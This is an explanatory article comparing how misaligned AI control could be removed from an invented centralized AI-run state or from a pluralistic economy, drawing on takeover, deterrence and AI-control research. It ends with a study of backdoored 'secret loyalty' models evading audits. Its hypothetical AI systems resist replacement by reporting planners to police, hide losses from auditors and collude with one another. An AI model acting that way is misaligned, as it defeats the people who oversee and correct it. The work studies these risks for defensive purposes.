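# Whether misaligned AI control is easier to remove from a centralized state or a pluralistic economy

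## What would it mean to remove AI control from a state or an economy?

Misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Most research concerns prevention, meaning how to train systems that do what people mean and how to catch those that don't before they gain any influence. A smaller body of work covers the situation after prevention has failed, when such systems already decide much of what a government or a market does. The question then is whether people can take those decisions back, and whether this would be easier in a country that runs everything through one AI system or in an economy where thousands of firms each run their own.

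### How misaligned AI could hold power

Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. Developers train a model on examples and feedback rather than programming its goals directly, and they cannot fully predict how it will behave afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways this goes wrong. In goal misspecification, developers set a target that poorly represents what they intended. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an unintended goal from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

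*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so a ministry can lose control of its purchasing while the cabinet still controls policy. Misaligned AI control here means a situation in which misaligned AI systems, rather than people, in effect decide what a state or an economy does, even if a minister still signs every order. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Similarly, switching off an AI system does not by itself give anyone the ability to run what the system ran.

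AI can come to control a state or an economy without a coup. A House of Lords Library briefing for members of the UK Parliament's upper house distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems work to undermine human oversight, from passive loss, where people stop exercising it. They may stop because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, because they trust automated decisions too much, or because they feel they must keep up with competitors that have automated. Gradual disempowerment is researchers' term for the loss of human influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses "slow capture" for a loss of control that takes years, as staff forget how to do the work and oversight weakens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats gradual onset as the most likely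 kind.

Passive loss of control becomes misaligned AI control when the systems' goals diverge from their owners' and nobody can notice or object. As long as the systems still do what their owners want, people have lost little besides oversight.

Even an AI system that sought power might have reason to avoid force. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that attacking people would invite retaliation, including attempts to shut the system down, whereas a wealthy AI system could pay people to work for it. Bales compares this to nations, which often gain more from trade than from war. The argument is based on incentives rather than observations of any AI system, but it suggests that a search for visible seizures of power could miss a good deal of AI control.

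### Two invented cases

Real countries lie between the two cases below, and governments buy much of their AI from firms. The pure cases make the contrast easier to see.

The first hypothetical country, Arvenia, is a centralized AI-run state, meaning one whose administration, police and army depend on AI systems under one chain of command. Over ten years its government has given a single AI system the work of every ministry. The system drafts the budget, decides who receives a pension, ranks officials for promotion, assigns police patrols and clears military orders, many of which go straight to drones. Its developers trained it to keep measured public disorder low, and it has come to treat any plan to replace it as disorder, so it flags the planners to the police. The president, who sees the country only through the system's summaries, signs what it drafts. Earlier rulers could not have built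 such a state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that advanced AI could remove that need. Forethought worries about a small group of people using loyal AI to seize power, but a ruler who has dismissed the soldiers and clerks also has nobody to turn to if the AI proves disloyal.

The other case is a pluralistic economy, in which many firms, agencies and countries choose and run their own AI systems. Some eight thousand firms in thirty countries have handed purchasing, lending, hiring and pricing to AI. Some firms rent a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can switch it off. Others use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, so no provider can recall it. Developers trained most of these systems to raise measured revenue. Many have drifted into favouring suppliers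 whose AI systems favour them in return, hiding losses from auditors, and steering credit away from companies where people still make the decisions. Each firm's board believes it could stop using its AI system tomorrow. Together, though, the systems determine who gets loans, jobs and goods, so misaligned AI controls the economy.

Arvenia's AI system is a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops the whole. The economy has redundancy, spare copies or parts that keep a system working when others fail. An engineer might therefore expect AI control to be easier to remove from Arvenia. But Arvenia's system also directs the police who guard the data centre, while nobody in the economy goes to prison for cancelling a software contract. The economy may also have less redundancy than it appears to. If many firms' systems have the same model, supplier or flaw, they can all fail at once, which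 engineers would call a shared failure.

### Correction and removal

Removal means ending misaligned AI control and keeping it ended, so a shutdown that lasts only a week does not qualify. People can remove control by shutting systems down, replacing them or taking away their authority. An AI system that still runs but only gives advice, which people can and do reject, no longer controls anything.

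*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the fullest early treatment of the idea that human responses can limit misaligned AI, which it calls "correction". Correction happens when people notice that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. This can be easy, as when a laboratory sees its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, or very hard, as when a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

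Carlsmith thought it plausible that people would contain even quite harmful failures, such as AI systems that steal money or seize infrastructure, and that each serious incident would prompt wider responses, including product recalls, new laws, international agreements, and perhaps previously unthinkable bans. The supporting examples are that nuclear accidents contributed to a large cut in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, nuclear weapons have spread less than one might have predicted in 1950, and societies have refrained from cloning humans. These examples are a limited guide to removing AI control because, apart from nuclear power, they are mostly cases in which societies held back from a technology, and none of the technologies could act to protect itself.

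Carlsmith gives several reasons why correction can also fail. AI capabilities may grow too fast for laws and habits to catch up. Caution may make firms and governments perform worse than reckless ones. And a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, as long as openly seeking power is not worth the risk of detection. Carlsmith concluded that correction might well be enough to avert catastrophe, but that this is not guaranteed.

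Much of Carlsmith's discussion concerns an AI system that is still seeking power, whereas removal, as defined above, begins once the system has some. For that later stage, Carlsmith considers the possibility that people might share power with the AI. If they could not correct it, or were unwilling to make the sacrifices that correction would require, they might compromise with it or confine it to one domain. Carlsmith regards such a situation as already dire and doubts that it would be stable, since the AI would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more power. The result could be lock-in, in which a set of goals or institutions becomes extremely hard to change.

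### The six steps of removal

Removal can be broken down into six tasks, and each looks different in Arvenia and in the economy.

1. Notice the problem. In Arvenia the AI system writes the reports that would reveal it. In the economy each firm sees its own accounts and little else.
2. Identify its source. A run of strange lending decisions might come from a misaligned system, from a fraud or from a recession, and people who blame the wrong cause will fix the wrong thing.
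3. Agree to act. Enough people with authority or leverage have to move, and often they have to move at about the same time.
4. Reach every copy. Arvenia may have a handful of data centres and some backups. The economy has thousands of installations under many legal systems.
5. Replace the work the AI did. Pensions still have to go out, and shops still need stock.
6. Prevent its return, whether from a backup, through a new purchase of the same model, or because the next system has the same fault.

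Gruetzemacher, who writes for emergency planners, divides the handling of an incident into detection, verification, containment, neutralization and recovery. The two lists mostly match. Containment cuts an AI system off from the data centres, networks and power it needs. Neutralization eliminates the threat before anyone restores those services, because restoring them too early would undo the earlier work. The lists differ mainly on the third task. Gruetzemacher's more drastic measures need approval at ever higher levels of government, and Gruetzemacher largely assumes that people still occupy those levels and can act, which may not hold under misaligned AI control.

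The tasks also need not strictly follow the numbered order. Gruetzemacher's most extreme measure, an emergency shutdown of power and production, would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Leaders who expect such damage will hesitate, and Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to authorize a shutdown if society has prepared to live through it. Work on replacement may therefore have to start before any agreement to act.

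People can also skip a step by luck. An Arvenian minister might replace the system with a cheaper one without noticing that anything was wrong. That would end the old system's control, but the new one could have the same defect.

### Capture, harm and removal

Discussions often conflate three separate questions: how easily AI gains control, how much harm it then does, and how easily people can end its control. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls dictatorships far more vulnerable to algorithmic takeover than democracies, which is a claim about how easily AI gains control.

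How easily an AI system can capture a state or an economy only partly indicates how easily people could remove it. Arvenia is easy to capture because the AI system needs the trust of only one office. It might also be easy to free if that office has kept a working off switch and some clerks who remember the paper forms. Without them, Arvenia is just as easy to capture but very hard to free. An economy whose firms each test and choose their own suppliers could take decades to capture and decades to free. If the firms all rent hosted models from a few providers, those providers might free it in a day by making a few decisions.

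The harm AI control causes should also be kept separate from how hard the control is to remove. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, place twelve loss-of-control scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. This supports treating damage and removability as different quantities. We can't use it to place Arvenia or the economy, because the scales are arbitrary and Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment as too uncertain. Other scales merge damage and removability. The top level of the Institute for Security and Technology's scheme combines ineffective corrective measures with large-scale harm, which leaves no obvious place for AI control that is mild and permanent.

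On Bales's analysis, AI control could be both mild and permanent. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good lives, and from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. Citizens of the invented economy could be thoroughly disenfranchised while their wages rise and the shops stay full. They would then have little reason to look for a problem, and even less reason to make the sacrifices needed to fix it. Severe harm would give people a reason to act, but it may also destroy the institutions they would need to do so.

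### Who acts, and against how strong an AI

How easily AI control can be removed also depends on who is trying to remove it. Insiders, such as engineers, officials and army officers, may have passwords and keys. The public can strike, vote or stop buying. Foreign states can impose sanctions, cut off supplies of computer chips or attack. Arvenia has few insiders, and its AI system watches them. In the economy, almost every manager is an insider at some firm, but each can cancel only that firm's contract. Control is relative to who holds it, so one group may succeed in removing the AI's control without another group benefiting. For example, a foreign army that destroyed Arvenia's data centres would end the AI's control without giving control to Arvenians.

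The AI's strength matters at least as much. Carlsmith thinks whether a bid for power succeeds depends on both the system's capability and the opposition it meets. In a later essay, Carlsmith considers the extreme case of a lead large enough for complete world domination, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. An AI system with that advantage would prevent its removal from either Arvenia or the economy. Carlsmith finds such an advantage disturbingly plausible if capabilities rise very fast, but not at all certain, because many slightly weaker AI systems would exist by then and people could have used them to strengthen their defences.

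That reply seems to favour the pluralistic economy, where people might ally with some AI systems against others, as Bales suggests. One weakness, which Carlsmith acknowledges, is that those allies could themselves go rogue, meaning that they operate outside human control in ways their developers and users did not intend. They could do so together or one at a time, and if there are long gaps between them, people have time to deal with each before the next. How likely they are to go rogue together depends partly on how similar they are. Copies of one model are highly correlated in their alignment, so if one of Arvenia's copies has bad goals, the others probably do too. Carlsmith thinks some correlation plausibly persists even between models that different companies train by similar methods.

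The comparison between the two cases therefore matters only over a middle range of AI capability. People can remove a weak system from both Arvenia and the economy, but they can't remove an overwhelming one from either. In the middle range, Gruetzemacher classes regaining control as extremely costly rather than impossible. Gruetzemacher argues that physical shutdown controls on energy supplies, which only people can operate, could turn some impossible cases into costly ones. That would widen the middle range.

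## Could outsiders bring down an AI that runs a state?

Foreign governments have the most force of any group that might try to remove misaligned AI control. Arvenia's AI system monitors Arvenian engineers, officials and officers, but it does not command the police or armies of neighbouring states. Those states may also have missiles, skilled hackers and influence over who can buy computer chips. An AI-run state also seems to present them with few targets: a handful of large data centres at known locations, and a single chain of command that fails if its top fails.

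### Data centres as targets

The computers that run large AI systems are hard to hide and even harder to move. A conventional data centre covers around 100,000 square feet, according to Mint's *Decoded*, and those for advanced AI can be much larger. All of them need steady electricity, cooling and fast network links, so an attacker can disable one by hitting the power or cooling equipment, even if the servers survive. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the largest AI data centres give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground.

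Such attacks became common in 2026. In March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby (Fortune, 2026). In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Mint reports that the strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. The buildings also housed three supercomputers with American-designed chips, which Russia has struggled to buy since it invaded Ukraine.

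A government that centralizes its computing is easier to attack. South Korea replaced its scattered military computer centres with one hub for more than a thousand systems from the army, navy, air force and defence ministry. North Korean hackers broke into it in 2016 and stole about 235 gigabytes of classified files, according to War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (2025). Besides stealing files, hackers can stop a system from running. In 2024 Ukrainian hackers reportedly destroyed 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data centre whose customers included oil, aerospace and telecommunications companies.

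Outsiders have also often brought down regimes that were meant to last. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, lists foreign intervention among the main reasons why past governments have been unstable. Outsiders ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. They can also unsettle a state without invading it. The paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. That kind of influence would probably do less in Arvenia, because the AI system that drafts the president's orders has no obvious reason to envy the neighbours, even if the president might.

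### What a network loses with its hubs

Network science offers some numerical support for attacking the centre. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (*Nature*, 2000), compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. They grew the other one node at a time, making each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many.

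They then deleted nodes and measured the average shortest path between the remaining nodes. Deleting 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not lengthen the average path, because nearly all the deleted nodes had few links. Deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the evenly linked network, the choice of nodes made no substantial difference.

A network that loses enough nodes breaks into disconnected fragments. The evenly linked network broke up after losing about 28% of its nodes. The scale-free network broke up at about 18% when Albert and colleagues removed the hubs first, but it only shrank slowly under random losses. Real networks were more fragile when their hubs were removed. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, randomly removing 2.5% had no effect, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path between nodes. The map broke up after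 losing about 3% of its best-connected nodes (fewer than 200), and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke up at 6.7%.

Arvenia's chain of command depends on its centre even more than these networks do, because every ministry answers to one system. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Albert and colleagues removed nodes that nobody repaired or replaced, whereas a state can move its headquarters to another building. They also measured whether nodes could still reach one another, but a node that has lost contact may keep working. A police data centre with its own copy of the AI system could keep assigning patrols after losing contact with the capital. Human officials who are cut off from headquarters tend to start making different decisions, but identical copies of one model, with the same goals and standing orders, might need much less communication to keep acting together.

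The result also suggests that a pluralistic economy could be vulnerable. The Internet and the web both proved vulnerable even though nobody runs either from a centre. Albert and colleagues noted that their findings went against the usual belief that attacks on distributed networks are less successful. Markets produce physical hubs as well. The world's densest cluster of data centres is in Ashburn, Virginia, and Marx (2025), in *Dateline Ashburn*, quotes the district's congressman calling that concentration a "huge problem". An attacker could therefore do great damage to an economy by hitting a few places. But those places would lie in several countries, most of which would see the strike as an attack rather than as help.

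### Would states attack each other's AI?

Even if an AI that runs a state is vulnerable, someone must be willing to attack it. The best-known argument that other states would be willing comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. It argues that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, that state might develop weapons that could overwhelm even nuclear-armed rivals. Rivals could not trust its promises to use the AI peacefully, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait. They might begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

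A state might sabotage a rival's AI project because it fears that the rival will succeed, or that the rival will lose control of the AI. Hendrycks and Khoja, defending the idea, argue that a state which let AI systems design their own successors might lose control of the result, and that even its allies would then feel threatened. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists the fear that a rival will develop misaligned AI among the possible reasons for sabotage. On this argument, Arvenia's neighbours would have a reason to act even if they had no quarrel with its president.

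Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), writes that a government might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack without cause, or might overlook a new algorithm and fail to attack in time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model built with far less infrastructure than its American competitors used, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Arnold adds that closed, authoritarian states are harder to spy on, which would apply to Arvenia.

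Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people is a usable red line. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for rivals to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive an attack would have to be.

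This reply works better for a race between developers, where outsiders are looking for a research programme, than for Arvenia. Arvenia's neighbours would need to know whether the president or the AI system makes the decisions, and an obedient AI and a misaligned one could look much the same from abroad.

A second dispute is about how much sabotage can achieve. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage delays AI projects without stopping them. If an enemy corrupts a training run, its developers can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises the author watched, participants playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other, but both sides kept making progress, only more slowly. Even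 missile strikes had not yet halted AI development in the games the author had seen, though the author conceded that the sample was small. Games like these mostly reflect what their players and designers believe, so they are weak evidence about what real strikes would do.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful even if it is imperfect. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protecting its projects, which leaves less for research, and it may choose less dangerous methods. That is a reasonable defence of a policy for slowing a race, but it does little to show that sabotage could remove an AI already in power. If sabotage only delays Arvenia's AI system by six months, the system is still in charge afterwards.

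MAIM is also meant for an earlier stage. States would strike before a project is finished, while its owners may still choose to stop. Arvenia's neighbours would face an AI system that already directs an army and can prepare for their attack.

### One command, many copies

Arvenia has one chain of command but may have more than one data centre. Suppose the AI system runs at *n* sites, any of which could restart the others, and an attacker destroys each with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is *pⁿ*.

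| Chance of destroying each site | All of 3 sites | All of 7 sites | All of 20 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 73% | 48% | 12% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 82% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each site would probably eliminate an AI system with three sites, but would probably fail against one with seven. To have a 90% chance of eliminating a system with twenty sites, the attacker would need about a 99.5% chance of destroying each one. Adding a few sites is therefore an effective defence, and a centralized state can arrange it with a single command, which is easier than coordinating thousands of separate firms.

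However, the attacker does not have to destroy everything at once to end the AI's rule. Governing a country takes far more computing power than storing a copy of the model. If Arvenia's AI system needs at least five of its twenty sites to run the ministries, an attacker with the same 90% chance of destroying each site has about a 96% chance of leaving it with four or fewer. The first attack would very probably stop the AI from governing, but it would also very probably leave at least one copy intact. Whether this amounts to removal depends on what happens next.

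If the attacker can find the surviving sites and strike again with the same odds, each site has a 1% chance of surviving both attacks, and the chance of destroying all twenty rises from 12% to 82%. A third round raises it to 98%. These figures assume that nobody rebuilds or copies anything between rounds. An embargo would help prevent this. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the supply of top AI chips and equipment fragile enough for a powerful state to cut it off for months or even years. Further rounds would achieve much less without such an embargo, or if there were a secret site.

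The other large assumption is that sites fail independently, and real attacks often violate it. Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the Iranian strikes took out two of the three AWS zones in the Emirates at the same time, which defeated backup plans that relied on several zones in one region. A flaw in shared software could similarly disable many sites at once, however far apart they are. If there is a 50% chance that one flaw lets hackers into every site, they have at least a 50% chance of disabling all of them, whether there are three or three thousand. A single chain of command could make this worse, because a forged order or a corrupted update from the top might reach every copy.

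Two cases from 2026 show how much it helps to keep copies far apart. A Russian attack destroyed a data centre of the hosting company MiroHost in Kyiv on September 23. Only about one customer in twenty suffered, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of an article in *Scientific American*). AWS said in September that it could not restore data held only at two of its damaged sites, but that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Restoring a service is different from recovering its data, as Mint points out. Arvenia's AI system could lose last week's pension records and still govern, as long as a copy of the model survived somewhere with enough computers to run it.

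Copies of the AI abroad would complicate an attack, since the attacker might have to bomb a neutral country. But if Arvenia ran those copies on computers rented from a neighbour, the neighbour's government could have the computers switched off without using force.

Redundancy can also protect the AI system's goals from decay, through the digital error correction that Forethought describes. In its simplest form, a computer stores several copies of the same data and uses the majority version when they differ, so the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially as copies are added. Calculations can be protected in the same way if several machines perform each step and the most common answer becomes the input for the next. The duplication required grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion roughly doubles it.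 Protecting against larger accidents, such as an earthquake, requires keeping copies in distant places.

Error correction preserves a misaligned goal as faithfully as a good one, so outsiders could not just wait for Arvenia's AI system to wear out. However, the mathematics behind error correction rests on the assumption that errors occur independently. Forethought concludes that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy an institution that has spread its copies widely enough. A foreign attack would be deliberate, but to succeed it would have to reach distant sites at nearly the same time or keep the survivors from rebuilding.

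### Nuclear weapons and hardened sites

If Arvenia has nuclear weapons, its neighbours may rule out an attack before they work out how many data centres they would have to destroy. Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works because retaliation is nearly certain, as the victim can see the missiles coming, knows who sent them, and keeps enough weapons to strike back. These conditions would protect an AI system in command of the weapons just as they protect a human government. A cyberattack could also bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the United States' 2018 nuclear policy, under which a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might lead to a nuclear response. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Arvenia's neighbours might likewise tolerate its AI system rather than risk nuclear war, especially if the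 system kept to its borders and paid its debts.

It is also unclear how such an AI system would respond to threats. MIRI notes that deterrence works only on a party that weighs harms and benefits. Arvenia's AI system might give up a lot to avoid the disorder of a war. It would be much less likely to give up power, since it counts its own replacement as disorder too. Foreign pressure could therefore win concessions on trade or borders without making the system's removal more likely.

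The dispute over underground data centres is mainly about how much computing has to survive. In the earlier article, Wildeford and Delaney argued that a sufficiently motivated military could build hardened centres or spread the work over many places. Hendrycks and Khoja may well be right that the largest sites cannot easily be put underground. But running an existing model takes much less hardware than training a new one, so a small bunker might preserve a copy that could rebuild the rest, even if it could not run every ministry in the meantime.

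*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. If Arvenia hardened its AI in this way, its neighbours would lose these quieter options first and be left with the ones most likely to start a war. They might also consider disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse or cutting the country off from the internet, but both would harm ordinary Arvenians.

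Making AI systems more resilient could also make a misaligned one harder for outsiders to remove. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI systems and their suppliers more resilient, so that the country can survive a dangerous transition without racing or threatening preventive attacks. Their RAND colleague Mazarr also favours restraint and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. This may well make war less likely, but spare sites and protected power supplies would serve a misaligned AI system equally well if it later came to control them. MAIM's supporters instead advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and to build data centres far from cities, where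 an attack would kill fewer people. Following this advice would make it easier for outsiders to free a state from AI control, but also to attack it for any other reason.

### When there are no outsiders

All of these options require a foreign government that the AI does not control. Forethought observes that foreign intervention would no longer matter under a single world government, which it considers a real possibility. World government has been technically feasible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence that it won't arise in the future.

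Forethought then considers whether anybody could overthrow what it calls a dominant institution. Such an institution has unchallenged military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems at least as capable as people, and tries to keep its position. Loyal AI systems would do all the work it needs, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to cooperate. They could also outnumber everyone else and watch for threats. In 2022, computing power that may match or exceed a human brain's rented for about ten dollars an hour, and Forethought expects the price to fall a long way. Even constant surveillance of every person would then take only a small part of the economy's output. The institution might need much less surveillance than that, since it would mainly have to stop others from building weapons that could destroy or rival it, and from leaving for parts of space beyond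 its reach.

On these assumptions, Forethought argues that such an institution could last for millions of years. It claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and it considers AI systems that faithfully serve the goals their makers chose. It explicitly leaves aside whether stable institutions would be possible after a misaligned AI takeover. A misaligned AI would need to solve the problem its developers failed to solve, by ensuring that its own copies and successors keep its goals as they learn. Forethought suggests methods the AI could use, such as frequently resetting copies to a tested state, having them check one another, and deciding important matters by majority vote. If these failed, the copies might come to disagree, and people might find allies among them.

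Cybersecurity is Forethought's main source of doubt about whether others could threaten a dominant institution. Some hacks might cause worldwide problems only if power is highly centralized. One flaw could disable all of Arvenia's data centres for the same reason. Under a world government, though, there would be no foreign states to exploit such a flaw, and any hackers would live under the AI's surveillance.

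## Could people inside an AI-run state take back control?

Between 1946 and 2008, most dictators who lost power unconstitutionally fell to people who worked for them, and few fell to foreign armies. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 such dictators, roughly two-thirds of all those who lost power in that period. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32, and foreign intervention 16. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, and assassins killed the remaining 20.

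Revolts have become more common since the Cold War. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* describes an update of Svolik's data to 2012, which found that the share of autocrats ousted by revolt had tripled from 4% to 12%, and had reached a quarter in 2010–2012. Coups accounted for as much as half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s, but their share later fell below 10%. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute part of that decline to changes in Western foreign policy after the Cold War (*The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*). Coups still happen, though. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a dataset with 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024.

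Both routes depend on people who can refuse orders. A coup may need very few active supporters. According to Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Forces that small win because the rest of the army stands aside, out of sympathy, fear of bloodshed or a belief that the coup has already succeeded. A revolt usually succeeds when soldiers will not fire on the crowd. Officials can also restrain a ruler without overthrowing anyone. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

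### When AI does the work of soldiers and officials

Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse because they have relatives in it or fear a future trial, but these reasons don't apply to drones. Arvenia has few soldiers left who could refuse such an order, and few clerks who could obstruct orders by deliberately losing paperwork.

A coup would also need a different target. Plotters who arrest a dictator have usually captured the person who makes the state's decisions. A colonel who took Arvenia's palace would get only the president's desk and daily summaries, and the AI would still control the state. To remove it, the plotters would have to reach the data centres or cut its links to the police and army.

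Strikes and uprisings would also be much less effective. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that if AI does all economic and military work, people have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert. Forethought adds that governments funded by oil often become less accountable because they do not need to tax their citizens, and that the same could happen to a government funded by AI revenue.

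People may keep some leverage over an AI-run state while it still depends on their work. Arvenia has automated its ministries, most of its policing and much of its army, but people may still drive the lorries and repair the cooling pumps. A strike by the few hundred people who maintain the data centres could do more than a march by a million pensioners. Their leverage would last until robots could do the repairs, so Arvenians would have a better chance of removing the AI early on than after another ten years of automation.

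Any such group would first have to organize without attracting attention. Harari recalls in an interview with Spotmedia that Romania's communist secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height and still could not follow everyone all the time. Cameras, phones and AI analysis could make such constant surveillance possible. His present-day example is Iran, where facial recognition cameras identify women who drive without a hijab, and the authorities may confiscate their cars.

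Heavy surveillance leaves room only for very small conspiracies. Suppose each person who joins a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it, through informing or carelessness, and that these chances are independent. A plot of 60 people then has about a 5% chance of staying secret, and a plot of ten has about a 60% chance. If AI surveillance raises the risk to 20% per person, the plot of ten has only an 11% chance, while a plot of three still has a 51% chance. These percentages are invented for illustration. Three people can't hold a capital city against an army, but they might be able to shut down the AI if it ran in a single data centre and they had access to the power supply.

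Hacking is another option for a small group. Forethought warns that a few people with far better hacking abilities than anyone else could take over many military AI systems at once, especially if the same AI had designed them all and reused the same software. Shared software would also help Arvenians who wanted to disable the drones. However, the attackers in Forethought's scenario have the better AI, while in Arvenia the best AI is the one people are trying to remove. The Arvenians would need a capable system of their own, probably from abroad.

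Officials would also have to know how to do the work. In Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, Harari calls AI systems "bureaucratic natives", better suited than people to running banks, courts and ministries. He most fears a "collective dementia" in which people no longer understand the financial and legal systems that govern them. This would make it harder for officials to refuse orders as well as to take back control. A pensions official who does not understand how the system calculates payments cannot tell an improper order from a routine one, so has no particular reason to refuse it.

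### Loyalties that could outlast the ruler

Forethought's report describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal only to them. They could build systems with a secret loyalty, which appear to serve the law or the public while working for somebody else. Or they could keep the most powerful AI, such as systems for hacking or weapons design, to themselves.

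Secret loyalties matter most for removal because they could survive when the system carrying them is replaced. Forethought imagines a chief executive who orders a company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors, and eventually an army buys AI systems whose loyalty no person inserted directly. The executive might die in the meantime. Death has always limited a dictator's rule, but 80,000 Hours points out that an AI-run government could preserve a ruler's values after the ruler dies.

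A misaligned goal could spread in a similar way without anyone planting it, if Arvenia asked its AI system to design its own replacement.

Arvenians could try to detect such a problem by testing the new system. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, deliberately gave small models a hidden loyalty to test how well auditors could detect it. They trained three versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician. The models were trained to do this only when a user already seemed to hold extreme views that favoured the politician, and otherwise to behave as ordinary assistants. In new conversations that met these conditions, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not fit, and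 at most 1% where the politician was someone else.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking at their internal workings or training data. They tried five techniques, including asking the models directly about their loyalties and writing the beginning of a confession for them to finish. None of the techniques found the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician the models favoured, even when the auditors knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. Without that knowledge, an automated auditing agent did no better than the five techniques. Another AI model that read samples of the training data could pick out the suspicious examples, although it became less precise as those examples became rarer.

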